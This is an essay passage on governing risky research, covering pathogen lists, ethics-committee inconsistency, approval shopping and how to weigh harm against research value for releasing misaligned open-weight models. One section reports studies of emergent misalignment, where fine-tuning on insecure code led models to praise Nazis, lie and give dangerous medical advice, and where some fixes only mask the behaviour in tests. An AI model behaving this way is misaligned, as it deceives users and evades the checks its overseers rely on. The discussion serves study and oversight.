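The main advantage of a list is that two people who use it will usually reach the same answer. This matters a lot in a field where two committees at NeurIPS rarely flagged the same papers. A list also protects researchers, who can find out before they apply whether they need a review, and gives universities less reason to block harmless work out of caution.

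Tuberculosis research shows what can go wrong without a list of agents. The 2024 policy's list specifically excluded the bacterium that causes the disease. After the 2025 order replaced the list with a general description of danger, officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Critics pointed out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. A good list would have quickly settled whether the order covered these projects, which were still on hold more than a year later.

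A list of organisms can include only those someone has already worried about. AI makes this limitation worse, because a model can propose a sequence that resembles nothing on the list. The 2024 policy partly allowed for this by including new toxins and pathogens that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, but Category 1 still began with a list of named agents. The lists were due for review about every two years and the policy every four, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

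*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the American change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. That is fair, although the new policy still contains a list, this time of seven results. The change is probably an improvement for AI-designed organisms in a laboratory, because it no longer matters whether anyone has named the organism before. It does not improve the rules for AI models themselves, which the policy leaves out even though they are one of the most likely sources of the unfamiliar dangers it was meant to address.

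A list can also name types of models instead of organisms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined them by computing power. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as six times the model's parameters times the amount of training data. For the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, that gives about 2 × 10²⁴, roughly twenty times the biological threshold. The Arc Institute, which announced Evo 2, is a non-profit and might not have counted as a company, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the announcement.

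Such a threshold can be applied very consistently because computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. The drug-discovery software that found thousands of toxic molecules in a few hours would need only a tiny fraction of 10²³ calculations, while a huge model trained on plant genomes might be harmless. Any fixed number also becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

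A list of warning signs would suit AI models better. A university could ask whether the training data include viruses that infect people, whether the model is meant to design new biological agents, and whether the team will release the weights. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats biological data as something to govern separately from biological AI tools. A "yes" to any of the questions would send the project to a committee before training and again before release, but would not forbid it. Both reviews would come earlier than a conference could act.

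American universities that receive federal life sciences money already have to set up suitable committees by January. They would need to add someone who understands AI, since the 2026 policy requires members with expertise in the life sciences but does not mention machine learning. The federal monitoring group could update the warning signs every year and publish examples of projects that did and did not need a closer look. This system would not cover private companies without federal funding, and a committee could still make a bad decision. But a team building the next model like Evo would know in advance that it had to ask for a decision, which someone other than its own advisers would have to make.

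## Why institutions describe the same risk differently

Most risky AI projects aren't on any government's list, so reviewers have to describe the danger themselves. Suppose a university team wants to build a model that predicts people's political views from their online posts. They would train it on posts and survey answers about politics from 600 volunteers. They would then run it on two million public accounts to study how opinions change between elections, which is expensive to do with polls. The same model could help a campaign choose its targets, an employer reject applicants, or a government find its critics.

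### Four descriptions of one model

An IRB, or any other committee that protects participants, would mainly describe the risk to the 600 volunteers, some of whom could lose friends or a job if their survey answers leaked. The committee would ask for a clear consent form, secure storage and early deletion. It would probably say much less about the two million account holders, because American rules exempt most research on publicly available information and tell IRBs not to consider the long-range effects of new knowledge.

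Even so, two IRBs could disagree about whether the study has 600 subjects or two million. The two million account holders would be subjects if the team's guesses about their politics, which many of them have never stated, counted as identifiable private information. The eCFR text's examples of private information are behaviour that people expect nobody to observe and information, such as a medical record, that they expect to stay confidential. A guess based on public posts doesn't clearly fit either.

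A panel like Stanford's would start with harms to society, because its founders set it up to cover what IRBs leave out. Its members might worry that campaigns will make different promises to different voters, that the model will misread people who write in dialect, or that people will stop discussing politics online. They would ask the team to commit to addressing each problem.

A KEF, one of the German committees that advise on research open to misuse, would ask whether a government could use the model directly to find its opponents, and how much damage that would do. The German Joint Committee's example of a model that guesses sexual orientation from portraits raises much the same concern. The KEF would have little reason to discuss whether the model misreads people because of their dialect, since that could happen without anyone misusing it.

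A NeurIPS reviewer would receive a finished paper, so she would probably describe the risk as a gap in the paper, such as no discussion of surveillance, or as a problem with the release, such as a plan to let anyone download the model.

These four risk framings are choices about which harms count, to whom, over what period and compared with what alternative. They can place conflicting demands on a project. The IRB would like the team to delete the volunteers' posts, while the conference wants outsiders to be able to check the results. Stanford's panel might want the model to work equally well for every group, but a KEF might prefer it to work badly on the minority that a hostile government was most likely to persecute.

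### The same protocol, different decisions

Different mandates explain only part of the variation, because committees with the same mandate also disagree. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent an identical application to twelve British research ethics committees, whose members didn't know that others had it too. The proposed trial would randomly assign premature babies who needed blood transfusions to either continue or stop milk feeds during the transfusion. Some hospitals already followed each practice, and babies would take part unless their parents opted out. Nine committees eventually approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered this form of consent invalid.

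England's Health Research Authority, which oversees 67 committees, also asks groups of them to review the same real application. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two of these exercises and from the trial with babies. They counted the points each committee raised and worked out how many were common, meaning raised by at least half of the committees.

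| Study under review | Committees | Decisions | Common points, as an average share of all the points a committee raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk feeds for premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 32% |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a bed with their parents | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |

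The committees raised 130 different points between them on the herbal medicine study, with only eight in common. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why similar discussions had led to different decisions.

The committees disagreed about risk somewhat less than the figures suggest, since many of the rarer points were about the wording of forms. In the two official exercises, the committees also knew they were being compared and could not question the researchers. Some unfavourable opinions might have changed after a conversation with them, as many objections to the trial with babies did.

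The American evidence is mixed on whether review boards judge the same study alike. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* found that the boards at 14 sites of one study mostly chose the same level of review and took a similar amount of time. But *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research* reports that boards assessed the risks and benefits of an HIV project differently, even though its eleven clinics shared a single protocol. Both were health studies. The closest equivalent for AI is the NeurIPS test in which two sets of reviewers seldom flagged the same papers.

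### Which harms, and for how long

Reviewers sometimes count different harms because they define the same term differently. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) distinguishes four definitions of "dual use". One covers things with both civilian and military uses, and another covers anything that people could use for good or bad ends. A campaign that used the political-views model to manipulate voters would count as a dual-use concern under the second definition but not under the first.

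Experts in a large survey also interpreted the same risk differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 AI experts rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their ratings, which helps to separate real disagreements from misunderstandings. One of the risks was about the welfare of AI systems. When asked who was responsible for addressing it, the experts disagreed about whether the question meant harm to the AI or harm to people. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts.

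Reviewers can also reach different figures because they consider different periods. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a hostile government gets hold of the political-views model and uses it against its critics. A reviewer who considers only the two years of the study would put the total risk at about 2%, while one who considers the next twenty years would put it at about 18%. They could argue about these totals without realising that they agree about the annual risk.

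A risk assessment that covers a longer period also has to allow for political change. A file listing the probable views of two million people may do little harm under the present government, but a copy could still exist under a much worse one.

### Compared with what?

Reviewers may also assume different things about what would happen without the project. Companies and campaigns already guess people's politics from their data. The university's model adds little risk if a similar one will be publicly available within months, but it could add a lot if nobody else is likely to build one as good.

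The rules for research on people partly settle what a study's risks should be compared with. IRBs must ignore the risks of treatment that patients would receive anyway, and the rules define minimal risk by comparison with daily life and routine examinations. Gale and colleagues used a similar comparison when they told the British committees that their trial carried no research-related risk, since hospitals already used both ways of feeding the babies. Societal harm has no agreed comparison, so each panel member may have a different one in mind.

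The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows how much such assumptions can matter. It counted as a catastrophe, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. On average, the experts saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause one by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a 12% chance if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For competition between AI developers, the estimate fell from about 17% to 7%. The researchers described these efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

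### Little evidence about rare harms

Nobody keeps a reliable count of how often governments have used academic models to find their critics, so reviewers have to make rough judgements, which can vary greatly with the wording of the question. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but one of them set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, whereas Saeri and colleagues set it at one million. Two reviewers who cited these different estimates might think they disagreed far more than they did.

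The experts also had different priorities. Each picked the three risks that worried them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. There was still some agreement, since random picks would have put each risk on 12.5% of the lists.

Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top worries but only twentieth for severity. The experts rated severity only in their own areas but could pick their top worries from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have stood out more to them. If so, a mixed university panel could have the same problem, because its members spend much of their time judging projects outside their fields.

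Ethics committees may also lack relevant knowledge. *A Call for a Public Health Agenda for Social Media Research* describes interviews in which university IRB members worried that boards often don't know enough to review social media studies properly.

### Disciplines and values

Some disagreements would remain even if every reviewer had the same facts. A political scientist might first ask whether the model measures opinion accurately, while a security researcher might ask who could steal it. Having both on a panel is useful, but they may still disagree about the main problem.

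A harder question is whether inferring people's politics from public posts is wrong even if it harms nobody. Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick (2018), in *From “a Fair Game” to “a Form of Covert Research”*, interviewed 19 members of British university ethics committees about research on social media. Some members with less experience of such research wanted researchers to get consent for any use of people's posts, while others considered public posts "fair game". More experienced members had more nuanced views. Interviewees generally worried less about harmless topics, such as shoe preferences, than about sensitive ones, such as radical religious views. Political views are presumably closer to the sensitive kind.

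This was a small pilot study, and most invitees did not take part. But it suggests that experience could bring committee members somewhat closer to agreement. Public opinion may be harder to reconcile. *Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media*, a review of earlier studies, found views that ranged from outright hostility to great enthusiasm, and some people held contradictory views.

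The three committees that rejected the trial with babies also seem to have disagreed with the other nine about whether silence can count as consent.

### What shared definitions could settle

| Source of difference | What institutions could settle by agreeing on terms | What they would still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Which harms each body considers, and which harms nobody considers | Whether an IRB, for example, should weigh harm to society |
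| Period | How many years an estimate covers | How much a distant harm should count |
| Comparison | What a reviewer assumes will happen without the project | Whether others really will build the model, and whether that excuses building it |
| Evidence | What "likely" and "catastrophic" mean | How likely the harm is, until someone collects better records |
| Disciplines and values | What each reviewer is supposed to assess | Whether people may infer private views from public posts |

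Shared definitions would help most with the first three. The team could write half a page on who might be harmed, over what period and compared with what, and send it to every reviewer. The IRB and the KEF could still give different advice, but the researchers would know whether the two reviewers disagreed or had considered different questions.

Someone also needs the authority to use the definitions. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested the public documents of five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, for a total of 75 cases. The scenarios covered university AI policy in general, including coursework, student appeals and research. In some, an AI system helped a person. In others, it carried out a delegated task, and in the most advanced, it acted largely on its own.

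The documents settled six of the 75 cases outright. In another 14, they named someone to decide and provided criteria, a procedure and a way to have the decision reviewed. The other 55 cases (73%) had no complete route to a decision. The universities did best when AI only helped a person, with a complete route in 16 of 25 cases. They had none for the 25 cases where AI acted largely on its own. All five could handle AI-assisted literature reviews, but none had a complete route for synthetic research evidence or autonomous research.

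Poudyal found no case in which current rules directly contradicted each other. The most common problem, in 50 cases, was that a document named a responsible person or office but gave too little guidance on how to decide. A research office then has to frame the risk itself, and the next person in the job may frame it differently. One person did all the coding, and the results probably make the universities look less prepared than they are, because Poudyal read only public documents and set strict criteria.

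### When variation reflects local knowledge

Defenders of local review argue that committees should differ because the people they protect differ. For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American review boards, all of whom preferred local review. One described a study of parenting skills meant for young mothers with little family support. Her board knew that the hospital the researchers had chosen took only private patients, so many of the mothers who most needed the help would never hear about the study. A board in another state could easily have missed this.

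But none of the interviewees gave a clear example of a difference in local moral values. Klitzman concluded that boards seemed to differ more because of their institutions' culture and history, and the personalities of chairs and outspoken members. The interviewees also worked for local boards, so they had a reason to defend them.

*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) defends variation in boards' decisions by comparing boards to sentencing judges. It argues that a formula would treat similar cases alike but leave out facts that matter morally. The paper therefore accepts some inconsistency so that boards can use discretion, and discusses safeguards to limit the inconsistency. This is a good reason not to replace committees with a scoring sheet, but it doesn't justify differences that a committee can't explain.

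Local knowledge could help protect the 600 volunteers in the political-views project. A committee at a university with many exiled students might know that a leak could endanger their relatives in their home countries. But the two million account holders could live anywhere, so no committee has local knowledge of them all. A committee has good reason to decide differently from others if it can point to a local fact that changes the risk. Otherwise, the difference may depend mostly on who took part in the decision.

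### Shopping for approval

Researchers can use variation between committees to shop for approval when they can choose their reviewer, the new reviewer doesn't hear about an earlier refusal, and nothing relevant has changed. Asking a second committee can be reasonable, since the team may have redesigned the study or the first committee may have misunderstood it.

Repeated applications can get a project approved even when most committees would refuse it. Suppose four out of five committees would refuse the political-views project. The team's first application would have a 20% chance of approval. If the team could apply to five committees that decided independently, the chance of at least one approval would be 67%. With enough applications, the most lenient committee would effectively determine whether the project went ahead.

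Researchers could also avoid a strict committee without applying twice, for example by letting a co-author at another university lead the study. Countries differ on what needs review. In an example cited in *Clinical governance and research ethics as barriers*, testing a leaflet for older patients required an ethics review in Belgium, Slovenia and the UK, but not in Austria, France, Germany or Switzerland.

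The United States requires most joint studies of people to use a single institutional review board (IRB), which prevents contradictory decisions within a study. It also addresses a concern described in *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, where Jerry Menikoff is cited as suggesting that responsibility becomes diffuse when many boards review the same study. But the lead institution could still shop for a favourable board, because it may propose which one to use, although the funding agency has to accept the choice.

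Some of these boards are commercial, and Klitzman's interviewees worried about conflicts of interest. Outsiders can't easily check whether commercial boards are more lenient, partly because many don't take part in research on their work. Klitzman et al. report in *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs* that only seven of 30 commercial boards took part, compared with nine of eleven academic boards. The four largest commercial boards all refused, though they may have had good reasons.

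A simple remedy would be to ask applicants whether anyone has already reviewed the project and, if so, to attach the decision. A second committee could still approve a project that the first had rejected, but it would have to explain why it disagreed. Many committee members would probably welcome this. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, a survey on multi-site medical trials, 82% of ethics committee members and 76% of researchers thought that a committee that approves a trial should communicate with those at the other sites and share extracts of its decisions.

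Funders, KEFs and conferences could ask the same question. This would be especially useful for AI, because a project can pass through several kinds of review without the reviewers speaking to one another. If a KEF had advised against the political-views model, NeurIPS would then find out before deciding whether to publish the paper.

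## How case-by-case review weighs harm against research value

Reviewers who agree on which harms to count still have to decide whether a project is worth its risks. Germany's DFG and Leopoldina, in *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility* (2022), suggest asking whether the potential damage outweighs the potential benefit. Few researchers do this in writing. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. The researchers acknowledged possible misuse in 57% of the papers, but explicitly weighed harm against benefit and stated a decision in only four (7%). Four teams withheld their code or restricted access to it for security reasons, while 21 made it public.

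### What a committee has to work out

A committee should start with what the project adds to the danger that already exists, usually called its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing models that anyone can download:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
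4. Look for evidence that the model makes things worse.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the extra risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

For example, the paper judges the added risk of fake sexual images from open image models to be considerable. People had made such images with photo-editing software for years, but open models let someone with no particular skill produce them of a specific person. In early 2024 it judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but models have improved so much since that a committee would have to repeat the assessment. The paper also compares seven earlier studies of misuse with the six steps and finds six of the studies incomplete.

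*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its safeguards.

Comparing a model only with the latest alternatives can also mislead a committee. If every team shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the previous one, a field can reach a very dangerous model in ten small steps. The committee could guard against this by also comparing the model with what was available two or three years earlier.

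Next, the committee has to estimate how likely the added harm is and how bad it would be. DFG and Leopoldina also want it to consider whether anyone could control the consequences.

Some decisions are also harder to undo than others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends a more thorough risk assessment before an open release because nobody can reverse it. A team that shares a model with only ten laboratories this year can still open it to everyone next year. Waiting therefore has some value even when a release is probably harmless, since the committee may learn something in the meantime.

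Safeguards also have drawbacks. Delaying or withholding results makes it harder for other scientists to check the work. If a team shares its model only on request, someone has to answer the requests, and a small laboratory without the right contacts may not get access.

Finally, the committee should ask what would be lost if nobody did the research, which is also one of the German guiding questions. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges that the six steps leave out both this question and the benefits of releasing a model. A committee that used only those steps would learn a lot about the danger but have little basis for deciding whether to accept it.

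### Research on models that misbehave

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave much more widely. They trained a model to write insecure code when people asked for programming help. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. AI companies let customers train models further for their own purposes, so a customer could cause the problem by accident.

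Researchers who followed up this discovery have mostly published their methods but withheld the misbehaving models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested ways for companies to prevent the problem. The researchers used the original insecure-code data, which had evidently reached other groups. They published their code, but wrote that access to harmful training data and to details useful to attackers might need extra safeguards.

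In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in models' training data. They published their code but did not release their misaligned models or training data for general use. They argued that the benefits of understanding the problem outweighed the marginal risk because such attacks were already public knowledge. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) answers "N/A" to a checklist question about safeguards because the team used its misaligned models only for evaluation and did not release them.

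Neither of the first two teams mentions a committee in its statement on ethics or impact. Vetter and colleagues point out that no human subjects were involved, so an ordinary ethics committee would have had little to review. The researchers seem to have weighed the harm against the research value themselves, in a paragraph or two. Their conclusions may well have been right, but they didn't need approval from anyone outside the team.

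The added risk from one more misbehaving model looks fairly small. *Position* (2026) describes models trained only on unusual but harmless tastes. About 5% of their coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 4% that Kaczér and colleagues found after training on insecure code. A model whose answers express a wish to rule the world is also not especially useful to a criminal, who would probably prefer an obedient one. The more likely risks seem to be that someone passes the model off as a normal assistant or downloads it without reading the warning.

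However, the effect is not always easy to reproduce. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of twelve open models became misaligned consistently. A ready-made misbehaving model would therefore save some work for both other scientists and wrongdoers.

The research has also been useful. Kaczér and colleagues found that their most effective methods reduced the wider misbehaviour by about 95% on average, though some made it harder for the model to learn other things. Mixing in a small amount of carefully chosen safe data worked best overall. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* shows that stopping training early can help, because models learn the intended task before they start to misbehave. According to *Conditional misalignment*, some common remedies only hide the problem, so the model behaves well in ordinary tests but misbehaves again when a question resembles its training data.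 A company that didn't know this might sell a model it wrongly believed it had fixed.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a university group wants to train an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to misbehave. The group hopes to learn why models misbehave and then publish the model. The committee considers whether the group should release everything, give the model only to researchers who apply for it, or publish its findings and keep the model private.

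The numbers in this example are invented. A full release has a research value of 100 points, and a serious case of misuse that would not otherwise have happened subtracts 10,000 points. Two reviewers disagree only about the chance of such a case, which the worried reviewer puts ten times higher than the optimistic one does.

| | Full release | Release on request | Findings only |
|---|---|---|---|
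| Research value | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Cost of vetting requests | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Optimistic reviewer** | | | |
| Chance of added misuse | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Expected harm | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Net value | **90** | 84 | 59.9 |
| **Worried reviewer** | | | |
| Chance of added misuse | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Net value | 0 | **75** | 59 |

The optimistic reviewer would release the model to everyone, while the worried reviewer would release it only on request. If a third reviewer thought harm was ten times more likely again, with a 10% chance under a full release, publishing the findings would be the only option still worthwhile, at 50 points. Release on request would score minus 15.

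The reviewers only need to agree on whether the chance that full release causes serious misuse is above or below about 1 in 600. Full release is the better choice if the chance is lower, and release on request is better if it is somewhat higher. This is still hard to judge, but it is easier than estimating the chance with no reference point.

The two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Choosing release on request loses six points if the optimistic reviewer was right, while choosing full release loses 75 if the worried reviewer was right. A committee that gave both estimates equal weight would choose release on request, which scores 79.5 points against 45 for full release. It could also switch to full release later if the optimistic reviewer turned out to be right.

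In the example, vetting applicants removes nine-tenths of the danger. That figure would be too high if the group also published code that let a competent programmer rebuild the model in an afternoon. If vetting only halved the danger, the worried reviewer would value release on request at 35 points instead of 75. A committee should therefore review the code and the training data as well as the model.

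### Four ways to decide

The reviewers in the example choose the option with the highest expected value, but a committee could follow a different rule. It could set a ceiling on acceptable risk and choose the most valuable option below it. It could take a precautionary approach and refuse any irreversible release until there is good evidence that it is safe. Or it could apply a red line, which forbids a kind of research whatever its benefits. With the same invented numbers, these rules lead to quite different decisions.

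| Rule | Optimistic reviewer | Worried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Full release | Release on request |
| Ceiling: at most a 0.05% chance of serious misuse | Release on request | Findings only |
| Precaution: no irreversible release without good evidence of safety | Findings only | Findings only |
| Red line: nobody may train a model to misbehave | No study | No study |

Expected value is the only one of the four that fully counts the benefits. But it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 points as equal to a certain loss of 10 points, and it doesn't account for who gains and who loses. In this case, the scientists would get most of the 100 points, while the harm would fall on strangers who never agreed to the risk.

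A ceiling on risk protects those strangers better, because no benefit to science can justify going above it. But it would block a project that might cure a disease if the risk was just over the limit, and allow a pointless project just under it. A ceiling also requires a reliable estimate of the risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the example of commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It doesn't propose a similar figure for research on AI alignment, which lacks aviation's long record of failures.

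Precaution makes most sense when the harm could be severe, permanent and poorly understood. But stopping research can also cause permanent harm, for example if companies go on selling models with a hidden fault. The precautionary rule therefore works better for deciding whether to release a model than for deciding whether to do a study. The group can learn a good deal from its model while the weights stay on its own computers. Even release on request would break the rule, since any recipient could leak the model.

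Red lines don't need explicit estimates of harm or benefit, so nobody can get around one by choosing a convenient number. But their effects depend heavily on their wording. A ban on training models to misbehave would have stopped the studies that found ways to prevent emergent misalignment, whereas a ban on releasing such models would have allowed them. Some red lines also require an implicit weighing, such as the American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, under which someone must judge what counts as dangerous.

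The choice of rule hardly matters for most AI research. If nobody can think of a serious misuse, a committee will allow a full release under any of the first three rules. These rules lead to different decisions when a valuable project carries a small chance of disaster.

### Is weighing arbitrary, slow or too friendly?

Weighing can fairly be criticised as arbitrary, since the answer in the example changed with one guess. The points make this worse by making guesses look precise, and a reviewer who likes a project can always choose a small number. The other rules don't avoid the problem, since somebody still has to pick the 0.05% ceiling or decide what counts as good evidence. Weighing at least lets reviewers see which number the decision depends on. They would be less likely to simply follow the chair if they wrote down their estimates separately before the discussion.

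Written reasons also let other people check a decision to publish. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, gives three reasons for publishing: companies already sell such services, the measurements help defenders more than attackers, and without the measurements nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The team withheld its templates for producing manipulative content. An outsider could quickly test the first reason by looking for the companies. The second is harder to verify, and researchers could use the third to defend publishing almost any dangerous work.

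Delay is a more practical objection, since a team may want to publish before a rival does. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, eight of whom described boards that review their organisations' algorithms. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from them because their main jobs came first. Such delays are a good reason to review fewer projects and give members time for the work, but a weaker reason to skip review before releasing a model, since the team can usually publish its findings while the committee considers the model.

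Reviewers may also be too lenient with colleagues. A reviewer may need a favour from the applicant next year, and the university benefits from an exciting paper. Stanford's panel opposed no project in its first year, and German committees rarely oppose one. Most of these projects may have deserved support, so the low rate of opposition doesn't prove favouritism. But hardly anyone measures whether the committees are right. In the interviews by Hadley and colleagues, half of the eight boards had no stated measure of success or had yet to choose one. One of the finance boards judged itself by the lack of public failures, but a board could approve everything and still meet that standard by luck. Three of the eight boards had no power to make decisions.

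### Quick screening and staged approval

The usual remedy for delay is to screen every project briefly and fully review only a few. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes copying the American committees that oversee genetic engineering experiments. Some of those experiments are exempt, many need the local committee's approval, and a few also need approval from the National Institutes of Health. Jordan would likewise sort AI projects into four risk groups, the lowest for harmless projects such as software that adjusts a game to its player.

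There is decent evidence that such sorting is workable. By 2019, 1,362 biosafety committees were registered under the American system. In AI, the ethics chairs of the ACL language conferences sort flagged papers before any full review. This evidence doesn't show that the screeners picked the right projects, and the disagreement between NeurIPS committees is a reason to doubt that they did. A university could check by fully reviewing a random sample of the projects its screeners passed.

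Staged approval divides one large decision into several smaller ones. The committee could first let the group train its model on isolated computers, then examine the result before deciding about release. This suits the misbehaving model because nobody can predict how badly it will behave. When Vetter and colleagues trained four models on three kinds of harmful advice, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 17% to 35%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests whenever developers make an important change to the training data, the model's tools or the way they release it.

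Drug trials have long worked in stages, with small safety studies before large ones. Some of the boards described in Hadley and colleagues' interviews also review a project at several points and can attach conditions, but the interviews can't show whether this prevented any harm. Each approval may also make the next one harder to refuse. A review committee should therefore state, before training begins, which results would rule out releasing the model.

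### Precedents, outside members and appeals

Published precedents could make decisions less arbitrary. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a record of papers rejected as too risky, and suggested including each paper's subfield and the authors' institution. Listing the institution could show whether reviewers were harder on some universities than others. Navaie proposes a public log of what researchers withhold. Each entry would give the type of material, the level of access, a date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the people who made it, without revealing the dangerous content.

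Genetics is again a model, since a national committee used to hold public hearings on the most difficult projects. Nobody appears to have tested whether precedents make AI reviewers more consistent. A fairly easy test would be to send the same application to twenty committees, as British regulators have done, and give ten of them summaries of earlier decisions. Each precedent would need a date and a description of the models available at the time. Otherwise, reviewers might use a decision about a weak model to justify releasing a much stronger one.

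Review bodies can include outside members to guard against favouritism. American biosafety committees must have at least two members from outside the institution, while IRBs need at least one. Navaie would have the lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study, and at least one outside expert review each case. The most consequential cases would go to a permanent body that keeps minutes.

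Under Navaie's plan, the committee meets only when researchers want to withhold something, so it would never review a group's decision to release its misbehaving model to everyone. The lead researcher also helps judge their own case. Both faults would be easy to fix by sending risky releases to the committee too and letting the lead researcher answer questions but not vote. The plan is untested, and the argument for including outsiders rests mainly on the example of other committees. No one knows how often outsiders would change a decision about AI.

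Navaie would also let people appeal on the grounds that a restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction had outlasted its review date. At least half the members of the committee hearing the appeal would be new to the case. In the British trial on feeding premature babies, many of the committees' objections disappeared once the researchers had explained themselves, which supports giving researchers a hearing.

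But under this system the appeals would mostly come from people who want more openness, because the people a released model might harm don't know that a committee is discussing it. Any committee member should therefore be able to ask for a second opinion on an approval, and the group should have to wait for that opinion before releasing anything.

### Where red lines help

A university could set a few red lines and judge everything else case by case. A good red line prohibits work that reviewers can easily recognise, that is nearly always harmful, and that researchers can usually replace with a safer method. The bans on developing biological and chemical weapons meet this test reasonably well. A ban on training models to misbehave would not, because researchers train such models to find defences and often have no other way to study the problem.

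Such mixed systems already exist, for example at NeurIPS and at German universities with a peace clause. There is little evidence on whether they prevent more harm than either approach alone, partly because the harms are rare and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

Under a mixed system, a brief screening would send the misbehaving model to a full review, because the group plans to create harmful behaviour and publish the weights. The committee would probably let the group train the model on isolated computers, publish the findings and share the model on request for a year. The decision and its review date would go into the public log. A red line would apply only if the group wanted to add something much more dangerous, such as training the model to help people make biological weapons.
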